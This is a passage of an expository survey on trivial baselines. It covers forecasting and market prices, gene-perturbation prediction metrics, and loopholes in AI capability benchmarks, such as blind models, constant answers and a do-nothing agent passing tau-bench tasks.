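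| Data | Skill of the reference | Median model, difference | Best model, difference | Best linear probe, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon purchases | 0.008 | −0.002 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Favorita grocery sales | 0.103 | +0.007 | +0.023 | +0.092 |
| M5 retail sales | 0.043 | −0.005 | +0.013 | +0.033 |
| New York taxi pickups | 0.185 | +0.013 | +0.031 | +0.049 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.015 | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.057 |

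*(Skill in average precision, which stresses the top of the ranking: 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one.)*

No model scored more than 0.031 above the reference. On AUC, another measure, which weights every position equally, the median model did worse than the reference on all five datasets.

The last column shows that the networks contained more information than their forecasts did. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained linear probes on six of the models to predict whether each position would contain an event. The probes ranked events better than the same model's own forecast in 29 of 30 cases. Some of the gain came from training the probes on events, because probes of randomly initialised copies of the networks beat the original forecasts in 15 of 30 cases. But probes of the pretrained networks beat probes of the random copies in 26 of 30.

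Information is lost partly because some models forecast the median, which is zero whether the chance of an event is 1% or 49%, so it can't rank those positions. This can't be the full explanation, because the five models that report a mean or another output gained just as little. On the Amazon data, no method worked well, including decision trees trained directly on the past values, so the problem there may be the data.

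### Forecasts of world events

Language models now forecast events such as elections and company results, usually by giving the probability that the answer to a question is yes. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, because the squared error is 0.5² whether the answer is yes or no. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes this baseline in its scale. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, an uninformed guess gets 50%, forecasts that are as wrong as possible get 0%, and perfect ones get 100%.

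Always answering 50% is a weak baseline if most questions resolve the same way. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses, gives ForecastBench Brier scores from October 2025 of 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Both are far below the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But on a set of questions of which 11% resolved yes, someone who always answered 11% would score about 0.10. That score isn't directly comparable with ForecastBench's, which are adjusted for difficulty, but it shows why a Brier score should be reported with the base rate.

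For questions that people bet on, the current market price is a stronger baseline. Copying the price takes no skill, although it reflects the knowledge of many traders. *The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with this baseline and finds that 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown and none demonstrably beat it.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models from 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and finds no improvement as models grew. It also finds that superforecasters added much more information in the one round with published human forecasts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the forum post. A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still have information that would make the price more accurate, just as a model can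 pass the Clark–West test while losing to its baseline.

Most public attention has gone instead to comparing AI systems with skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the best AI entries are statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, and that because new AI entries arrive every two weeks, one will eventually overtake the superforecasters by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but both objections are reasonable.

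AI systems took the top two places in the open tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). People and machines answered the same questions, so the result makes parity between them more plausible. An AI system can therefore match expert forecasters while adding little to a market price, because the experts also find the price hard to beat.

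### When the naive forecast is hard to beat

The persistence forecast is hard to beat in markets because traders act on predictable price changes. If many of them expect a share to rise tomorrow, they buy it today, and the price rises at once. The remaining changes are mostly unpredictable, so the latest price is close to the best forecast of the next one. The same argument applies to exchange rates and the prices of bets on world events.

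Electricity prices behave differently because power is expensive to store, so traders can't buy it at night and hold it for the afternoon. Meyer and colleagues report that the company Macrocosm, two of whose researchers are co-authors, tested the t0 models on 29 months of hourly Texas prices. The models' average absolute error was 38% lower than that of a baseline that repeats earlier prices.

Information from outside the series also helps. t0-alpha, a smaller t0 model, halved its loss on German electricity prices when given the grid operator's forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. Across 30 fev-bench tasks with inputs known in advance, using those inputs raised its skill from 36.7% to 43.0%, although it did worse on 11 of the tasks.

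A short record also favours the naive forecast, even when the series is predictable. Ebrahim and colleagues generated monthly series from the kind of process that AutoETS, a classical smoothing method, assumes. With only two years of data, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. AutoETS could not detect the seasonal pattern from two cycles, so it fitted models without one.

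Ebrahim and colleagues gave the seasonal naive forecast the correct period of 12 months in that comparison, and much of its accuracy came from this information. In a variation on another seasonal process, the classical methods could use a 12-month period only if a statistical test found one, which was impossible with two years of data. The seasonal naive forecast then became plain persistence, and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26.

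Persistence does worst on a series with a steady trend and best on one that has stopped moving. The simulations of growth along an S-shaped curve include both situations. While the series was still climbing, persistence had up to 5.65 times the error of the best method. In longer series that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for persistence.

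## When the metric rewards predicting the average: gene perturbation models

Biologists often find out what a gene does by perturbing it, which means switching it off or making it more active, and measuring what else changes in the cell. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene shows how active it is. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use CRISPR, a tool for targeting chosen genes, to perturb different genes in different cells, then count the RNA from thousands of genes in each cell. A perturbation's profile lists each gene's average RNA level across all cells with that perturbation, usually on a logarithmic scale. Control cells go through the same procedure with a CRISPR tool that targets no gene.

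Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, so no laboratory can test every combination. A model that predicted the profile of an untested perturbation would help biologists choose experiments and drug targets. The obvious trivial baseline is to predict the average profile of all perturbations in the training data, whichever gene the user asks about. Several studies since 2024 have found that this baseline does as well as large neural networks, and researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in the networks or the metrics.

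### Seven networks against simple rules

The best-known comparison is *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025), which tested seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) pretrained on RNA counts from millions of cells. The other two, GEARS and CPA, were smaller networks built to predict perturbation effects.

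The first test used data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes that researchers had activated in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. One baseline, "no change", always predicted the control profile. The other added up the separate effects of the two genes:

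prediction for A and B together = profile of A + profile of B − control profile

This additive rule uses the measured effect of each gene alone, so it isn't strictly trivial, but it has no fitted parameters and uses no data on pairs. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule on the 1,000 most active genes. The overall result was the same on other measures, including errors on only the genes that changed most.

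The additive rule can't predict interactions, where the joint effect of two perturbations differs from the sum of their separate effects. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbation pair and a measured gene. None of the models found them better than the no-change rule, which predicts that a pair has no effect. That rule can find some interactions because its prediction differs most from the additive one where the separate effects are large. In most real interactions, the joint effect was weaker than the sum, so a rule that always predicts a weaker effect is sometimes right.

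The models' outputs suggest why they did badly. Whichever perturbation they had to predict, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave most genes the same activity. GEARS and scFoundation did change their predictions from one perturbation to another, but by much less than the real profiles changed. By the variance check described earlier, the first three models had largely collapsed.

The second test was harder, because the models had to predict the effect of perturbing a single gene that nobody had perturbed in the training data. The baselines were the average training profile and a small linear model:

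prediction = b + G W p

Here b is the average training profile, p is a list of ten numbers describing the perturbed gene, G holds ten numbers for each measured gene, and W is a ten-by-ten matrix fitted to the training data. If W is zero, the prediction is the average. On three datasets, none of the deep models consistently beat either baseline.

The same linear model consistently beat all the other methods when the numbers in p came from a separate experiment that had perturbed the same genes. For two of the three datasets, that experiment used a different type of cell. The responses were therefore partly predictable with the right information, but pretraining on millions of cells had supplied little of it.

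Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, which makes it less likely that careless use of the models explains the results. They also found a weakness in an earlier comparison that had favoured scGPT. The linear model that scGPT beat seems to have predicted no change for every new perturbation, which would make it a trivial baseline.

### Why the average scores so well

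A common metric in this field is the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and the true change from control cells. The invented example below shows how predicting the average can score well on this metric. Suppose most perturbations stress the cell, so genes A to D change in much the same way whichever gene the researchers perturb. Only the changes in E and F are specific to this perturbation.

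| Gene | True change from control | Predicted by the average | Predicted by a model that knows only the specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| E | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| F | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correlation with the truth | | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The average gets a correlation of 0.91 without any information about this perturbation. The model in the last column has all the information that distinguishes this perturbation from the others, but its correlation is 0.41. Researchers call the shared difference between treated and control cells systematic variation or control bias. It inflates scores much as pooling towns with different climates inflates the apparent skill of a rain forecast.

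*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) measured this shared shift in ten datasets. In one of them, 46% of the treated cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA is copied, compared with 25% of the control cells. Many different perturbations damage chromosomes, and these cells respond by ceasing to divide. When the metric was correlation across all genes, predicting the average beat CPA, GEARS and scGPT on all ten datasets for new single-gene perturbations. The scores of scGPT and GEARS also rose with the size of the shift across the datasets, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.95 respectively.

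Viñas Torné and colleagues then measured changes from the average of the treated cells instead of from the control cells. In the invented example, this leaves only the +1 and −1 of genes E and F to predict. All the methods scored low on new single-gene perturbations, with scGPT marginally ahead. The networks had seemed to predict perturbations mainly because they had learned the shared shift, which the average also contains.

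Metrics for categorical predictions have a similar weakness. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) used a majority vote for each gene to predict outcomes such as whether its activity goes up or down. This was 62 to 80% accurate on curated benchmarks, but its performance collapsed on the unfiltered data. The curation had made the task easier for this rule, which ignores the perturbation, and probably for the models as well.

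The average also does well on squared error because most genes don't respond to most perturbations. Control bias can't explain this result, since the control profile cancels out when the predicted change is subtracted from the observed one. Suppose a perturbation changes ten genes out of 1,000 by one unit each. The average misses all ten and is right about the other 990, so its total squared error is 10. A model that predicts the ten responses perfectly but is off by 0.1 on each of the other genes has an error of 9.9, almost the same as the average. If it's off by 0.2, its error is 39.6, nearly four times that of the average. *Diversity by Design*, a 2025 workshop paper discussed below, calls this signal dilution.

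The two problems need different fixes. Changing the reference from control cells to treated cells removes the shared shift from a correlation but does not affect squared error. Signal dilution remains unless the metric gives more weight to the genes that respond.

### A weighted metric and a ceiling

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, tried to separate these causes by simulation. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets that differed in eight respects, including the number of genes, the number of cells, the strength of the perturbations and the amount of control bias, and scored the average profile on each. Control bias correlated with the average's score on the correlation metric (r = 0.54) but hardly at all with its squared error (r = 0.04). In two real datasets, they shifted the control profile towards or away from the treated cells and found correlations of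 0.63 and 0.58 between the amount of bias and the average's score. In the simulations, measuring more control cells reduced the problem, but adding cells beyond about 1,000 helped little.

Their proposed metric weights each gene by how strongly it distinguishes one perturbation from the rest. For every gene, they compare the cells that received the perturbation with all other treated cells, using a t-statistic. They take its absolute value, rescale it to between 0 and 1, square it, and divide by the total so that the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With true profile yᵢ and prediction ŷᵢ, the weighted error is

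WMSE = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

They also define a weighted R². Let Δᵢ be the true departure of gene i from the average treated profile, Δ̂ᵢ the predicted departure, and Δ̄ = Σ wᵢΔᵢ the weighted mean of the true ones. Then

weighted R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ(Δᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)²

The average profile predicts no departure for any gene, so every Δ̂ᵢ is 0 and the numerator is Σ wᵢΔᵢ². Because the weights add up to 1, the denominator is Σ wᵢΔᵢ² − Δ̄². The score of the average is therefore

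−Δ̄² / (Σ wᵢΔᵢ² − Δ̄²)

which is never above 0. This holds for every perturbation separately, so a positive score means that a prediction did better than the average treated profile.

Mejia and colleagues also estimated the highest score a model could realistically reach. Single-cell measurements are noisy, so even a repeat of the same experiment would not score perfectly. They therefore split the cells with each perturbation into two random halves, used one half to predict the other, and treated the score of this "technical duplicate" as the ceiling. This partly answers Wheatcroft's objection that skill scores measure models against an unattainable perfect forecast.

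The duplicate also provides the best evidence against the older metrics. In the larger dataset, each half contained only 32 cells, and the duplicate came last on ordinary squared error, behind even the control profile. Since a real repeat of the experiment can score worse than a constant on this metric, a model's doing so doesn't prove that it has learned nothing.

However, the average is the better prediction for someone who wants the smallest total error over all genes, so squared error isn't wrong here. Like a persistence forecast, the duplicate varies as much as the outcomes do, so it beats the average only if its correlation with them is above 0.5. Shrinking the duplicate's departures from the average would reduce its squared error, so the duplicate isn't a strict ceiling on that metric.

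### Training on the weighted error

If squared error rewards predicting the average, training on it may push a network toward doing so. Mejia and colleagues tested this by training GEARS from scratch twice, once with ordinary squared error and once with the weighted error.

Training on ordinary squared error gave a median weighted R² of −0.068 on pairs of genes, about the same as predicting the average. Training on the weighted error raised it to 0.555, close to the duplicate's score. The predictions also varied between perturbations much more like the real profiles did. A correlation over only the responding genes improved too, although that metric uses no weights.

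These gains came on the easier task, where the network had already seen the effect of each gene alone. They don't counter Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' finding, because the comparison left out the additive rule. GEARS with its original loss, which is separate from these two, had already done fairly well on pairs.

The weighted loss helped less on new single genes. GEARS beat the average profile on the 5% of perturbations in which the most genes responded. For the weaker perturbations, the network may lack useful information about the new gene, and a different loss can't supply it.

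*Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, extends this work to several families of models. It reports that training these models on a weighted metric also improved their results on independent metrics, so the effect does not seem specific to GEARS.

### Easy and hard perturbations

Another ICML paper from 2026, *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, argues that whether deep models beat simple baselines is a badly posed question, because test sets mix perturbations that simple rules already predict with others that they don't. It introduces baseline saturation, which measures, for a single perturbation, how much of the range between the control scores a matching simple baseline already covers. Across nine datasets and six kinds of prediction task, the baselines had nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, and about 30% were "resistant".

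The deep models (scGPT, GEARS and PRESAGE) did better than the baselines specifically on the resistant perturbations. They were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not the size of the response. An average over the whole test set can hide a gain like this. Suppose a model scores 0.25 against the baseline's 0.10 on the resistant 30% of perturbations, 0.80 against 0.90 on the solved 40%, and the same as the baseline on the rest. Its average score is only 0.005 higher than the baseline's.

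Poor estimates of effect size can also hide the gain, because predictions that get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong may have potential skill but no actual skill. A biologist could use such predictions as they are to find which genes a drug target affects, but would have to recalibrate them to learn the size of the effect.

Comparing models on the test cases where the baseline did badly biases the comparison against the baseline. If two people guess the answers to yes/no questions, the second will still be right about half the time on the questions the first gets wrong. The second therefore seems far better on these "hard" questions, although both are guessing. If deep models and baselines made unrelated errors, a gain confined to the resistant perturbations could arise in the same way. Running another uninformed rule on the resistant cases would show how large this effect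 is, and only an advantage over that rule would count as evidence of learning.

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (November 2026) combined foundation models with a network that predicts responses, and compared them with the training average, a linear regression and CPA in four cell types. The networks scored in the same range as the simple predictors. Every method lost most of its accuracy on perturbations whose true response was unlike any in the training data. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* likewise attributes resistance to how much a response differs from the dataset's average. Even if deep models outperform simple baselines on these perturbations, they may still predict them poorly.

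### A correction or a rescue?

The weighted metrics appeared after predicting the average had scored better than the networks, and by construction they give no credit for predicting the average. It's reasonable to suspect that researchers changed the metrics because they disliked the earlier result.

Eric Kernfeld, who blogs as ekernf01, makes the sharpest version of this objection in *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025* (2025). The weights depend on how far each gene departs from the average in the test data, and one could make any prediction look poor by giving more weight to the genes where it turned out to be wrong. Kernfeld also points out that Bo Wang, a co-author of the paper, created scGPT.

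The objection holds for the average, whose poor score under the weighted metric is no longer a finding about the data. But the weights don't guarantee that other models will score well. A network that predicted random changes would have a higher weighted error than the average, so a score of 0.555 on pairs still needs an explanation.

Part of that explanation could be exaggeration. Suppose a gene rises by 2 units after 10% of perturbations and doesn't respond to the others, and that it gets a hundredth of the weight when it doesn't respond. Under ordinary squared error the best constant prediction is the mean, 0.2. Under the weighted error it is the weighted mean:

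(0.1 × 1 × 2) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.83

A model that always predicts 1.83 has a weighted error about 90% lower than one that always predicts 0.2, although neither uses any information about the perturbation. Wrongly predicting a response adds almost nothing to the error, because a gene that doesn't respond gets almost no weight. The reduction in error is smaller for genes that sometimes rise and sometimes fall, since their weighted mean is nearer zero.

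Mejia and colleagues describe a similar problem with the older practice of scoring only the responding genes. A network trained that way learns to predict high activity for any gene that responded even once. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) make the same point in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, slides answering criticism of their metrics, where they write that such a subset "lacks all negative examples". Continuous weights reduce the problem but don't remove it.

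A fair test would therefore compare each model with the constant that scores best on the weighted metric, just as a model scored on absolute error should be compared with the median, not the mean. Mejia and colleagues instead used the control profile and the ordinary average. The retrained GEARS can't have been merely repeating a constant, because its predictions varied between perturbations, but comparing it with the best constant would show how much of its gain came from exaggeration.

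Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, points out a practical problem with both remedies. If the new reference or the weights are calculated from all the perturbations, information from the test set enters the metric. If they are calculated only from the training set, the score depends on how the researchers split the data, and results from different splits aren't comparable. Palla accepts that the new metrics are better at exposing models that always predict the same profile, but worries that they are further from how biologists would use the predictions.

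At least part of the change can reasonably be called a correction, because Mejia and colleagues justified it with simulations and with the technical duplicate, neither of which depends on how well any network does. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* applies this approach to 13 metrics and 14 datasets, checking whether each metric separates positive from negative controls before comparing models. On the metrics that do, deep models beat the average, the control profile and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive rule. Checking the metrics first makes it harder to choose one because a favourite model does well on it, although the problem of exaggeration remains for the weighted metrics.

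Changing the reference is easier to defend than changing the weights. When Viñas Torné and colleagues switched the reference from control cells to treated cells, the networks' scores fell sharply, and someone trying to make the networks look better would not have wanted that result.

The most convincing reply to the sceptics keeps the same metric. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 600 models using ordinary distance between predicted and true profiles. On the dataset with 100 single genes and 124 pairs, the results were much the same as the sceptics'. On a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types, many models still did no better than simple baselines, but others were clearly better in all four.

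In the leukaemia cells, the best model closed 77% of the gap between the error of the training average and the estimated error of the experiment. This is a skill score whose maximum is set by experimental error instead of perfect prediction. The very simple prediction method described each gene by a list of numbers, found the training genes with the most similar lists, and averaged their measured responses. Lists from databases of protein interactions and from written descriptions of genes worked best, while those from models trained on RNA counts did less well. More elaborate networks did not improve on this method when they started from the same list.

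This result shows that a model can beat the average even on the metric that supposedly favours it, provided that there are enough perturbations to learn from and the model has useful information about the new gene. Signal dilution makes such progress harder to see, but it can't fully explain why scGPT and GEARS lost. But when Cole and colleagues predicted the size of the response to new drugs in a large dataset, none of the drug descriptions they tested convincingly beat the trivial baselines, though some did when the task was only to identify the genes that respond.

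### What competitors did with the metrics

A public competition tested how metrics work when people try to win on them. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams tried to predict the effects of perturbations in human embryonic stem cells. The organisers scored them on the average absolute error over all genes, on how well they identified the responding genes, and on a discrimination score, which measures whether a prediction is closer to the right perturbation's profile than to those of others. The idea for the discrimination score comes from an earlier benchmark, *PerturBench* (2024), which also included a baseline that receives no information about the perturbation, to simulate a collapsed model.

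Almost all the models had a larger absolute error than the baseline. The scoring did not penalise a team for doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams stopped trying to reduce this error and concentrated on the other two metrics. One team showed that the discrimination score rises when a model makes all its predicted changes larger. The third-place team chose a scaling factor to raise its score this way.

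The winning team found that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines on absolute error or on identifying the responding genes. It therefore gave its network two trivial predictions as a starting point: the average activity of each gene and how often that gene had responded in the training data.

The organisers added a prize during the competition for the best average rank across seven metrics. For the following year, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a panel of six metrics and a harder task, in which models must predict responses in cell types that have no perturbation examples in their training data. A broader panel is harder to exploit, but its metrics still have to be chosen, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* recommends choosing them by the intended application. Someone looking for a gene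 whose loss mimics a drug needs predictions that distinguish perturbations, so predicting the average is useless for that purpose. The average may be hard to improve on, however, for estimating the activity of every gene after a weak perturbation.

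## Trivial baselines in capability benchmarks

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its designers intend a high score to mean that an AI system has some ability, such as reading charts or handling customers' requests. A trivial baseline tests the benchmark as well as the systems that take it, because designers sometimes write tasks that a system can pass without the intended ability. The score a system can get without that ability is the benchmark's floor. If an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks, another system's score of 40% is very little evidence of the ability, and the designers need to repair some tasks.

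### Hiding part of the question

A partial-input baseline receives only part of each item, such as a question without its picture. It may be a large trained network and is trivial only in that it can't use the missing part.

In the 2010s, researchers began running such baselines widely in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, and in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount some of the results in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. On one visual benchmark, models that saw only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also saw the picture. In language inference, classifiers that read only the hypothesis scored well above the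 majority-class rate. This can happen if, for example, the people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "nobody".

Large language models have made the problem worse because they know so much. MMMU is a benchmark of college-level problems with figures, and GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the figures. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) used four-option questions to test models that accept text, images and sound. The models scored 34% to 48% with the text alone and roughly 70% to 80% with all the evidence, where guessing would score 25%. Some of the text-only score may be legitimate, since the text is part of the evidence. With only the four options, accuracy was 30%.

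Trivial baselines can get perfect scores on parts of some benchmarks. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise when an image doesn't answer a question. It used AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random unanswerable item above a random answerable one, so 50% is chance. In part of one benchmark, a classifier that used only the question text reached 100%, because the designers had made questions unanswerable by removing options or using standard templates. In part of another, a classifier that used only the image reached 100%, because the designers had masked parts of the images, which left visible traces.

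### Training a blind model on the test set

A blind score can come from what a model learned in general training, such as how tall refrigerators usually are, or from exploiting a pattern in the benchmark itself. Brown and colleagues found such patterns in two benchmarks that generate questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, which asks about counts, sizes and positions in videos of indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench, which includes questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

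An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could learn from patterns like these. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers train a blind model on the test set before releasing the benchmark. They divide the questions at random into five groups, train a small language model on the text and correct answers of four groups, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each group, so that every question is scored using a model that did not train on it. The improvement over the model's score before this training estimates how much a model can learn from the benchmark's text alone.

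| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

*(Gains come from unrounded scores.)*

On MMMU the training made little difference, so GPT-4o's blind success there probably comes from knowledge, although the gain in plain accuracy was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar. The training also reveals a difference between two benchmarks that look similar in an ordinary blind test. The untrained model scored close to random guessing on both MMStar (24.2), whose designers selected questions that need the image, and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

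The blind model trains on correct answers that no model under test would see, so its score is better read as a bound, like the score of the best constant on the test labels, than as a rival's result. But a model can learn the same patterns without the test answers if its developers train it on questions from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. The 20.4-point gain with the videos is therefore weak evidence of better spatial understanding, since the model gained 18.8 points without them.

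### Repairing a benchmark

To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The filters targeted questions with predictable answers, such as those about an object whose size was close to the average for its category. The trained video model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the videos fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. However, the gap widened this much for only two models. The filters also changed what the benchmark tests, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

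Filtering can also create a new pattern. If designers remove every object of typical size, a blind model can learn that the remaining objects are unusually large or small. The video model had trained on questions with the original pattern, so its score of 32.0 may understate what a blind model trained on the filtered questions would get. For this reason, Brown and colleagues retrain the blind model after each batch of removals in their automated version of the filtering.

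*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) gives an extreme example, a test of whether models can judge a speaker's feelings from a video clip when the words are misleading, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. Four language models read the transcript of each candidate clip, and the researchers kept the clip only if most of them misread it. Multimodal models without special training scored far below chance on these clips, but a rule that reverses a text-only model's answer scores 94.4%. The researchers therefore also report accuracy on 280 other clips, in which a facial expression or gesture is misleading and the words are a good guide. The reversal rule would do badly on this second set.

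Open-ended questions leave less room for guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 tasks about what an image or video implies, such as why somebody has stopped running after a bus. Models answer in their own words, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion the task's author set. In October 2026 the best of 25 models, GPT-6-astra, passed 53.6% of the tasks, while people passed 93.1%. Without the images and videos, the same model passed 6.6%, mostly on questions with two possible answers. It passed only four tasks on all three blind attempts.

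### What a partial-input score proves

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng et al., 2019) argues that a blind score near the floor doesn't prove a benchmark is sound, because a pattern may be visible only to a model that sees the whole input. Suppose every premise and hypothesis in a dataset ends with one full stop or two, at random, and the hypothesis follows from the premise exactly when the two endings match. Neither sentence alone helps predict the answer, so a hypothesis-only model can only guess, but a model that sees both can get every item right by comparing punctuation.

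A dataset can contain shortcuts that a partial-input baseline misses. Feng and colleagues built versions of an inference dataset to demonstrate this, then looked for such shortcuts in SNLI, a widely used real dataset. A model given the hypothesis and one additional word solved 15% of the "hard" examples, on which hypothesis-only models fail, though some of these may be lucky guesses. The possibility of missed shortcuts doesn't depend on the 15%, and it applies to repaired benchmarks too, including the new test set in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, where classifiers that saw only the question or only the image scored 47 to 48%.

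*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) argues that a high partial-input score shows that a model could reach that score without the missing part of the input, but not that models given the whole input ignore that part. The paper tested this by editing the context that accompanies a hypothesis to produce examples that hypothesis-only models are bound to get wrong. Models trained on the full input got most of these examples right, even though their training data contained the misleading patterns. The paper concludes that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs".

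This argument concerns a different question from Feng and colleagues' objection, and both seem correct. A high blind score is strong evidence against the benchmark, because a score at that level doesn't prove visual understanding, but it is weak evidence against any particular model. To find out whether a model uses the picture, an evaluator has to change the picture and see whether the answer changes, as in the shuffling test for collapsed models.

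A single blind score also doesn't show which questions are flawed. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where the picture contains the answer but the question and its options strongly suggest "gray". Their method combines an estimate of where a question's evidence lies with a record of how many models answer it when the image, the text or both are missing. They checked the results against human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The labels recorded whether people could solve each question from the picture alone, from the text alone, from either or only from both.

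### Always giving the same answer

BedBench is a benchmark of 13 tasks about computer-generated 3D objects, most of them built from coloured blocks. For each task, it reports the score of the best constant answer, which averages 36.7% over the tasks. The best of 16 models averages 51.5% and people average 70.0%, so the best model is less than halfway from the constant baseline to the human score.

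Scores differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one task, models have to say whether an object contains a column of blocks taller than a given height. The best model gets 90% right, but always giving the same answer gets 77%. When models have to count the blocks of every colour, the best one gets the complete answer right only 7.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. Strict marking doesn't fully explain the low score. Across 12 models with publicly available weights, the average error was 0.80 blocks per colour, while always giving each colour's average count would give 0.69. Five of the 12 models did better than this baseline.

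Models sometimes give the same answer to every question on their own. When the BedBench researchers removed the images, all three models they tested always answered 3 when asked for the number of visible floors, and were right 43% of the time. On a task about connected colours, all three always answered 0 and were right 51% of the time. An evaluator who saw only these scores might think the models had deduced something from the text.

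In another control, the researchers made a question about an object's volume multiple-choice, with five options and the correct volume always third. With the images, the 12 models' accuracy was on average 39 points higher than when they wrote the number themselves. Without the images, Gemma4-31B had no information about the objects but scored 100% because it always chose the third option. Shuffling the options prevents this. In BedBench's regular multiple-choice tasks, where the position of the right answer varies, always choosing the same position scores at most 37.3% on two tasks and 51.0% on the third task.

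Tests of computer code can have the same weakness. KernelBench tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors, and checks each program by comparing its output with a correct program's on random inputs. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found tasks in which the input hardly affects the correct output. One task applies the softmax function, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, and then averages them. The result is always 1/n, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/n is always right. Another task computes the larger of 0 and x − 2, which is always 0 if the test inputs lie between 0 and 1.

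A constant reply has even topped benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers.

### The agent that did nothing

Agents are AI systems that act, for example by calling software tools or operating a web browser. τ-bench tests whether they can serve customers of an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. When the conversation ends, a program grades it by comparing the database with the state it should be in and, for some tasks, also checking that the agent's replies contain specific text.

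Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

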